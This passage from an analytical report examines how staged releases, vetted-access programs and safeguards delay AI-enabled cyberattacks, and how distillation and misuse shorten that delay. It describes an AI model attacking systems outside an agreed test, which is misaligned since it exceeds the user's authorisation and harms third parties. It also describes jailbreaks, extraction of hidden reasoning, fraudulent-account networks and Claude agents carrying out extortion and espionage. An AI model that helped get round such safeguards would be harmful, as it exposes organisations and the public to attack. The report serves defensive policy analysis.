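About nine in ten of the flaws the model identified were real, but only 14% of the serious flaws it reported had a fix. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, and it may have missed some that projects made quietly. It also acknowledged that the projects' maintainers were overloaded, and several had asked it to slow down.

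Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why a model that finds flaws cheaply may not make software much cheaper to secure. In simplified form, their cost of each fix that a project accepts is

cost per fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / *N*

*G* is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, *V* is the cost of checking those reports, *R* is the cost of preparing fixes and tests, and *T* is the cost of the project's own review and release work. *N* is the number of real flaws.

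Suppose a model generates 1,000 reports at $10 each, 900 are genuine, and people's time costs $100 an hour. If each report takes an hour to check, and each genuine flaw then takes five hours to prepare a fix for and three to review, a fix costs about $922. Generating the reports for free would cut this only to $911. A head start is therefore worth much more if the model also speeds up the later stages. Anthropic had begun to shift its support toward those stages by June, when many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write fixes.

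### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI let in far more people than Anthropic did. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

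The main benefit for vetted users is fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates this with a request for code that exploits a published flaw. GPT‑5.5 declines when an ordinary customer asks. It writes the code for a vetted user but declines to try it on a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds a tool that tries the exploit on a live website.

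In August OpenAI reorganised the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model without its outer cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work, including attacks on systems they have permission to test. OpenAI measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

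| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself still refused them. A stolen Red login would therefore be much more useful to a hacker than a stolen Blue one. A Blue login still has some value, because it removes the filters and leaves only the model's refusals to get past.

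The early restricted models refused fewer requests than the public ones but weren't much more capable. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly better at hacking than GPT-5.5. That had changed by November 5, when the company announced GPT-6 Cyber for a few Red customers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

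Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, that is more than five times as many exploits as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Johnson reports that the owners have fixed all the flaws.

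These results come from OpenAI, and there is less evidence from ordinary members. SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, says that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort.

Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws that spring with help from Mythos Preview, but a stronger model still found 81 more serious ones in November. Defenders may therefore need another head start each time the models improve substantially.

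### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to around 20 companies, each approved by the US government. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) calls it the first frontier model an American company has launched under a government-managed access list. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected to need official approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

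The public launch followed on July 9, after more testing by the Commerce Department's CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source saying the administration had approved the launch. A White House official replied that companies need no such permission and decide for themselves when to release, which is hard to reconcile with a customer list that required government approval.

The 20 companies had the model to themselves for 13 days. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix, so a company that found one on the first day might not have fixed it before the public launch. The early access was more useful as a test. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse while still letting honest customers do normal work, and a small group is enough for that.

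### Creating a protective lag on purpose

With a staged release, attackers have to wait for both the public launch and a jailbreak, unless they have a quicker route, such as a vetted user's account or a rival developer's model. Glasswing's head start lasted 63 days, from April 7 to the launch of Fable 5 on June 9.

That is short by the standards of software security. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after they discover it, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. A flaw found on day 14 could therefore stay unfixed until day 104 without anyone breaking the convention. A well-staffed company can move much faster, as Mozilla did. But the organisations Anthropic added on June 2 got at most a week before Fable 5 launched. Some of them provide power, water or healthcare, and such organisations can rarely update their systems that quickly. The added organisations could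 keep using the less guarded model after the launch, which probably helped them more than the week's head start.

Anthropic had planned to end the head start once its safeguards were strong enough. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 seven days later. The safeguards must have been nearly finished on June 2, since outside groups tested them before the launch. Even so, defenders who planned around the June 2 announcement had little warning. Waiting longer would have had its own risks, because Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps with no safeguards.

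OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gave members more permissive versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the public could already use the standard versions, so members got no head start on the underlying ability. Any delay in attackers using that ability came from the safeguards on the public models, and British testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

A developer can also delay a model for everybody. OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra in August because the model had reached critical hacking ability in tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Such a delay holds attackers back, but it also keeps most defenders from using the new model to look for flaws.

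### Leaks from vetted users

A small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the group had affected its core systems.

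Vetted users had no head start over those people, who luckily were apparently only curious. A ransomware gang with the same contact could have had two months with the model while everyone else waited. But the leak did not put the model on sale, and Anthropic could in principle end those few people's access.

Leaks also become more likely as a program grows. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking access during the head start, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 members and 87% with 200. With thousands of members, a provider should assume that access has already leaked and plan to catch misuse quickly.

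Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that make a stolen password useless by itself. The keys should stop most remote theft of logins, but they won't stop a dishonest employee who has one. OpenAI has to catch that person through monitoring, and it warned in April that it may know less about who is using a model and why when customers reach it through another company's platform. Four months later, it offered both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Presumably it had either found a way to monitor those customers well enough or accepted knowing less about them.

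An honest customer can also cause harm if a model with few refusals attacks a system outside the agreed test. OpenAI's own models did something like this in the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident so that the model would keep to the systems a customer names.

### Defenders who are left out

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them by June.

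The benefit extends beyond Glasswing's partners, because everyone who uses Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes. But it doesn't reach systems that only one organisation uses. A small water company may run control software that its own staff have changed over twenty years, and no Glasswing partner will look for flaws in it. The company can't use Fable 5 to find them either, because Anthropic treats security assessments of industrial control systems as a high-risk use and blocks them for ordinary customers.

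Such a company could apply to a verification program or hire a firm that already has access. OpenAI's partners, including Accenture, IBM and PwC, can use Daybreak models on a client's behalf. The client never gets the model itself, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This limits the number of logins that could leak, but small organisations may not be able to afford the consultants. A cheaper option for open-source projects is Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security company Trail of Bits to help them turn findings into fixes. More than 30 projects, including Python, had joined when ITPro reported on it.

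Foreign cyber defenders depend on American companies and, since June 2026, American officials for access to frontier models. OpenAI complained that the government's process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners. Pesoli and colleagues argue that, for reasons of cost, access and strategic independence, defenders cannot safely rely on a few frontier providers and should be able to use open-weight models as well.

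### Commercial favouritism

The providers that decide who counts as trusted also want to sell to those people. The research firm Gartner expects companies to spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. Shao reports that OpenAI sees this market as an important way to increase sales to businesses. Admission to one of these programs is also worth money to a security firm, because it can then offer its clients better tests than a rival outside the program.

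According to mythos.one, Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell Anthropic's models. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the three companies run so much of the world's software that any fair selection would include them, and Google competes directly with Anthropic. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had turned away an equally important company that was neither a customer nor a reseller, but outsiders would need a list of rejected applicants to check.

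Google's program, Fairwind, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Google offers it to a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. A private company that uses Amazon's cloud may therefore have to become a Google customer to be considered. Access is valuable because vetted defenders can use Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model, without its cybersecurity restrictions.

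Members may also worry about what the provider learns from them. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of training. Some feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI then said that members could still opt out and that it wanted the data only to prevent abuse. The data could well help prevent abuse, but it is hard for members to check that OpenAI doesn't use it for anything else.

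*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes taking some decisions about access away from companies. It would let anyone use and download limited models for learning, require registration for more capable research models, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations whose use the provider records. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would set the tiers and access conditions. This would make it harder for a developer to reward its best customers, but the body would need to decide quickly. If it took three months to approve a hospital, open-weight models might catch up before the hospital got access.

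## Copying a closed model through its own service

Developers of open-weight models can catch up sooner by training on the answers that closed services sell. American companies accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect millions of these answers. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much it shortened the lag between closed and open-weight models.

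### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. A fine-tuning service trains a model on a customer's sample replies in the same way. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

Buying a closed model's answers costs little compared with developing a frontier model. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions. But the copier still needs a good model to start from and the computing power to train it, so distillation is mostly useful to companies that are already serious AI developers.

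A copier can also use the teacher model for other work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. DeepSeek could then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks and filter data.

### Why ability can transfer without safeguards

Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation substantially improved coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and the use of software tools, even with fewer exchanges (each a request and its answer) than the Chinese companies had collected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the gains can spread to other subjects, so a distilled model can help somebody reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the collected answers contain little about either. Anthropic gave no figures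 for these gains and has a commercial interest in presenting copying as dangerous, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Isolated facts should transfer less well than general skills, because the student can learn only what the answers contain. If nobody asks the teacher how to grow a particular bacterium, the student won't learn it from the teacher.

The student model may inherit none of the original's safeguards. A provider's safety classifiers run outside the model, so training on the model's answers doesn't reproduce them. A student can learn to refuse if its training data includes refusals, but a developer who collects answers about programming will get few refusals and can delete those. Training on helpful answers may also weaken refusals the student already had, as it did in the fine-tuning experiments. The developer can add refusal training, but simple jailbreaks may get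 past it, as they did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Classifiers that block dangerous questions therefore do little against a copier who asks harmless ones, but they can help when the copier wants a dangerous skill. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to collect hacking answers from Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they judged less well guarded.

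### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. According to Just Security, it later told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published evidence of organised distillation campaigns.

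Anthropic has given the most detailed numbers. In February it counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in September it published much larger totals.

| Company | Period or date of disclosure | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
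| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. This gave Moonshot realistic questions for free, and some Kimi customers were using Claude without an Anthropic account.

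On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign that began in early July and tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core group of the accounts to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic has said more about how it identified the companies. In Moonshot's case, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, though outsiders cannot check this without Anthropic's logs.

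China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry argued distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. The ministry is right about the technique, but its argument doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

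Lawful copying can shorten the protective lag as much as unlawful copying. If an open-weight model arrives two months early, defenders have two months less to prepare, even if its developer paid the closed service for every answer.

### Hidden reasoning, detection and contracts

A student model learns more from a teacher model's full written reasoning than from its answers alone, so OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the reasoning. Claude's API instead gives the customer a "thinking signature", a code that lets the service look up the reasoning when the conversation continues.

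According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the signatures and getting Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in new sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the campaign's operators also got around OpenAI's encryption without breaking it, by manipulating the model into reproducing its protected reasoning.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common way to extract that reasoning. It also strengthened the isolation between older and newer models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). OpenAI reported that in its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*,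 2026).

A determined copier can find usable extraction techniques even if very few work. Anthropic caught one company sending more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique, and then using the few that worked in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked, the company would have 24. Even when a service hides its model's reasoning, copiers can still train on the final answers.

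Providers therefore look for bulk collection as well. At the peak of its collection, Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A programmer's coding agent might send that many on a busy day, so a single account may not stand out. The pattern is clearer when hundreds of accounts send slight variations of one prompt. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect requests designed to draw out Claude's reasoning, and it can require customers it suspects to prove their identity.

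Closing accounts one at a time achieves little. The companies buy access through proxy services, known as "transfer stations", which create accounts with false identities and stolen cards. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them all at once.

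Contracts offer even less protection. Terms of service can forbid customers from training a rival model, but someone using a false name has little to fear from a lawsuit. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could train on some of Claude's answers without opening an account.

A developer that finds one closed model hard to copy can also switch to another. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. One company's defences will do little to lengthen the open-weight lag if a rival sells a similar model that is easier to copy.

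### What the US government did

In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaign, according to ASIS International. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies advised companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to watch for new customers who immediately use as much as they can.

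The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. Honest customers whom a provider wrongly suspects could then get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic had already apologised for doing something similar with Fable 5. Copiers test the quality of the answers they receive, so they may notice the change before an honest customer does.

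The US government had imposed few direct penalties by late 2026. As of October, it had not put any of the companies on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. Congress had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called for it to do so.

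A Commerce Department rule in force since November 19 may have more effect, although it concerns chips rather than copying. Data centres outside China now need a licence to supply Chinese AI companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut such controls by giving Chinese developers abilities they would otherwise need more chips to build. Anthropic replies that distillation on this scale also takes advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too.

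### How much of the catch-up is copying

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic was arguing against the view that Chinese developers had got around the chip controls through their own engineering and published research.

The agencies base their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is weak evidence of their effect. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Z.ai were for cleaning up data Z.ai had already collected, and many of those it attributes to Moonshot were for answering Moonshot's customers. The totals also leave out any traffic that Anthropic missed and everything the companies took from other providers.

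The agencies' account contains at least one error. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates their release to August and September 2025. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. That is long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but probably too short for Fable 5's data to account for most of Kimi K3's ability.

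Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much compute to train as GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Distillation could explain part of the difference, but so could better training methods or tuning for the benchmarks.

More recent reports suggest that copying and computing power both matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 and says the model's new design lets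 it match others about three to four times its size, which would be an engineering advance if true.

The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the collected answers and once without. If open-weight developers would have needed three more months to match the distilled version without distillation, then it saved them about three months. Anthropic could help by publishing its own experiments. The Chinese companies could run the test on their real models, but they have little reason to publish the results.

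If distillation explains much of the catch-up, the open-weight lag should grow in 2027, because leading models are now harder to copy. But the chip rule took effect at about the same time and could also lengthen the lag. Z.ai may be a better test than Moonshot, because it has its own data centre with Chinese chips, while Moonshot rents computing abroad. A long slowdown at Z.ai would be stronger evidence that distillation mattered, though the chip rule may slow Z.ai too.

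The evidence so far suggests that distillation saved these companies some time and money, but it doesn't show that they would have fallen far behind without it.

### Two effects on the protective lag

Selling access to a model can shorten the protective lag if an attacker gets past the safeguards, or if a copier uses the model's answers to release open weights sooner. Suppose copying moved the open-weights release in the earlier example from day 180 to day 120. The protective lag would still be 30 days, because a jailbreak would remain the quickest route. But if the leader's and the rival's safeguards both held, the lag would fall from 180 days to 120.

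Copying therefore matters most for attackers who can't get help from the closed services. GLM-5.3 may be an example. If Anthropic's account is right, Z.ai collected hacking answers from American models shortly before it released a model that could build complete attacks by itself. A novice whom Claude had refused could then get help from GLM-5.3, though nobody has shown how much of the model's skill came from the collected answers.

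A copy can also shorten the lag without open weights. Alibaba sells some of its Qwen models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API. If a developer distils a frontier model and guards its service poorly, attackers can use the copy through that service.

Keeping a model off public sale delays both copying of the model and attacks that use it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted customers can use. Project Glasswing's nine weeks may therefore have delayed copying as well as attacks.

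## Recorded misuse of closed services

Others besides Chinese developers get into closed services with fake or stolen accounts. Since 2025, spies, extortionists and fraudsters have used these services in real attacks, sometimes with one of the strongest models on sale. These cases support the claim, mainly for data theft, that safeguards can fail before open-weight models catch up. There is no public record of a catastrophe carried out through a closed service, and in several of the recorded cases an open-weight model could have done the same work.

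### How many attacks are on record

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. The list had 289 entries by November 17, 2026.

| Year | Recorded attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
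| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

In the other 197 attacks, AI only assisted a human. Many of the early entries are frauds that used a cloned voice or a faked video call, which don't require a frontier language model. Only 119 entries name the model, and only 146 have strong enough evidence for Miessler to call the use of AI confirmed.

The list counts published reports, so some of the growth may come from more people looking for misuse. It also leaves out most of what providers find. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for breaking its hacking rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Several accounts can belong to one operation, but most of those bans cannot have their own entries on the list.

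### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped at nearly every stage, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). It collected victims' logins, got into their networks and chose which data to steal. It read the stolen financial records to decide how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

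In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation by a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it was a security firm testing defences. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Anthropic's own investigators uncovered both this operation and the earlier one.

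These cases shortened the protective lag only if the attackers couldn't have got equivalent help from a model they could download. In 2025 they probably couldn't have, at least for the break-ins. By AISI's measure, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking for most of that year, and an agent that works alone for hours has to be more reliable than one that answers single questions. An open-weight model of the time could have read the stolen accounts and written the ransom note, which were much easier tasks.

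In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far through AISI's simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after it had stopped the espionage campaign. Open-weight models had therefore probably caught up with whatever model the spies used within about seven months of the campaign's disclosure.

A state-sponsored group could have assigned more people instead, so Claude may mostly have saved it labour. The extortionist seems to have worked alone and, without Claude, would have needed accomplices, who cost money and can talk to the police.

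### Stolen data and stolen access in 2026

The recorded case from 2026 that exposed the most people's data is probably a series of break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic found several of them using Claude. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

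Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

(The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October cost far more. But the AI tool that featured in it was one of Binance's own, according to Ori Segal, a security executive quoted by The Jerusalem Post, so it is a different kind of case.)

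Whether an open-weight model could have replaced Claude depends on when the attack took place. The cases in Anthropic's report run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. At the start of that period, an open-weight model would probably have needed more human help. By June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. Much of the affiliates' work was repeating ordinary steps, such as testing stolen logins and copying databases, and Anthropic acknowledges that no operation relied on an entirely new technique. By the summer, an open-weight model could probably have done most of this work.

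GLM-5.2 would also have been cheaper at list prices. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. But the affiliates paid even less, because when they broke into a company that used AI, they stole its API keys and ran their next attacks on its account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks.

A Russian espionage group may have done more strategic damage. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send malware to guests. Microsoft's researchers described the hotel method separately in July 2026, so Anthropic isn't the only source for that part.

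The group had built a system that tested its malware against security products and had AI agents rewrite it until it went undetected. A weaker model could plausibly do this too, because the system can test every attempt automatically and a failed attempt does little harm. A Russian intelligence service can also afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model. Losing its Claude accounts probably delayed the group but took away nothing it couldn't replace.

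A beginner has fewer alternatives to closed services. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that an inexperienced hacker had breached 14 companies while the two coding agents did the legwork. GLM-5.2 came out that month, but somebody who writes vague prompts may not know how to rent the hardware for it or connect it to hacking tools. This is among the best evidence that closed services have helped people who would otherwise have had to wait. The hacker also left gaping holes in the operation, so the agents had done expert work without making the hacker as careful as an expert.

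Bans haven't ended this kind of misuse. In October 2026, a month after Anthropic published its report, an attacker called CyberXero was reported to have used Claude Code in another campaign. The attacker reached the administrator pages of 429 WordPress sites and stole more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026).

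### Cases where a weaker model was enough

Some misuse of closed services requires far less than frontier capability. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as users across a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real people, who had to pay to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for the video calls.

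An open-weight model could also have written those messages. Better classifiers might not have helped, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app and no single conversation revealed the fraud. App stores and payment companies may be better placed than the model's provider to stop this kind of scheme.

The biology cases are harder to judge. Anthropic published five, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. One researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.

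By May 2026, when Anthropic discovered this, an open-weight model could probably have helped the researcher at least as much as Claude did. The safeguards therefore did about as well as safeguards on a closed service can. They couldn't stop the research, but they kept the researcher from getting more help from Claude than was available elsewhere.

In another case, the classifiers let Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, switch off an immune defence. The user reached the model through a reseller that served more than a dozen customers, and the application took about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. An open-weight model could have written an application too, but nobody has compared how good the science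 would have been.

### Which models criminals prefer

Attackers seem to prefer the leading commercial models when they can get them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers linked to China who pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. Another group tried to get a supply of disposable accounts by using a script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

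The criminal market also suggests demand for closed models. According to Cloud Wars' account of Google's research, Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit advertised as a private AI that runs on the seller's own machines, actually relies on commercial products including Gemini. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly used a different model, while its software stole customers' real Claude logins. The group probably used the Claude name because criminals and bargain hunters wanted access to it. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

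Nobody seems to have surveyed criminals about why they use closed services, but some reasons are easy to guess. Commercial models have usually been more capable than open-weight ones, and they come with polished coding agents and don't require users to have their own hardware. If an attacker uses a stolen account, its owner also pays for the usage, and the traffic looks like the owner's.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that groups OpenAI had banned were increasingly using several AI models, and were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. In one of the biology cases, a platform serving dozens of life scientists used a rival company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, a setup that may keep users from ever noticing a refusal.

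Open-weight models are more attractive for software that has to keep working after a provider discovers it, because a provider can cut off malware that sends requests to its API. Google's researchers found malware that used Gemini and malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, according to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*. Attackers have started to plan for being cut off. PromptSpy, Android spyware that uses Gemini, lets its operators replace the API key remotely.

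In Mali, someone used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped further design work but not the surveillance. In such cases, the closed service supplies engineering skill that is needed only once, and a weaker downloaded model handles daily operation.

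Switching should also get easier. Miessler lists 154 free programs that direct AI models through an attack, and several of the groups in Anthropic's report used one called PentAGI or a program derived from it. An attacker who has such a program has less reason to depend on one company's coding agent.

### What the record leaves out

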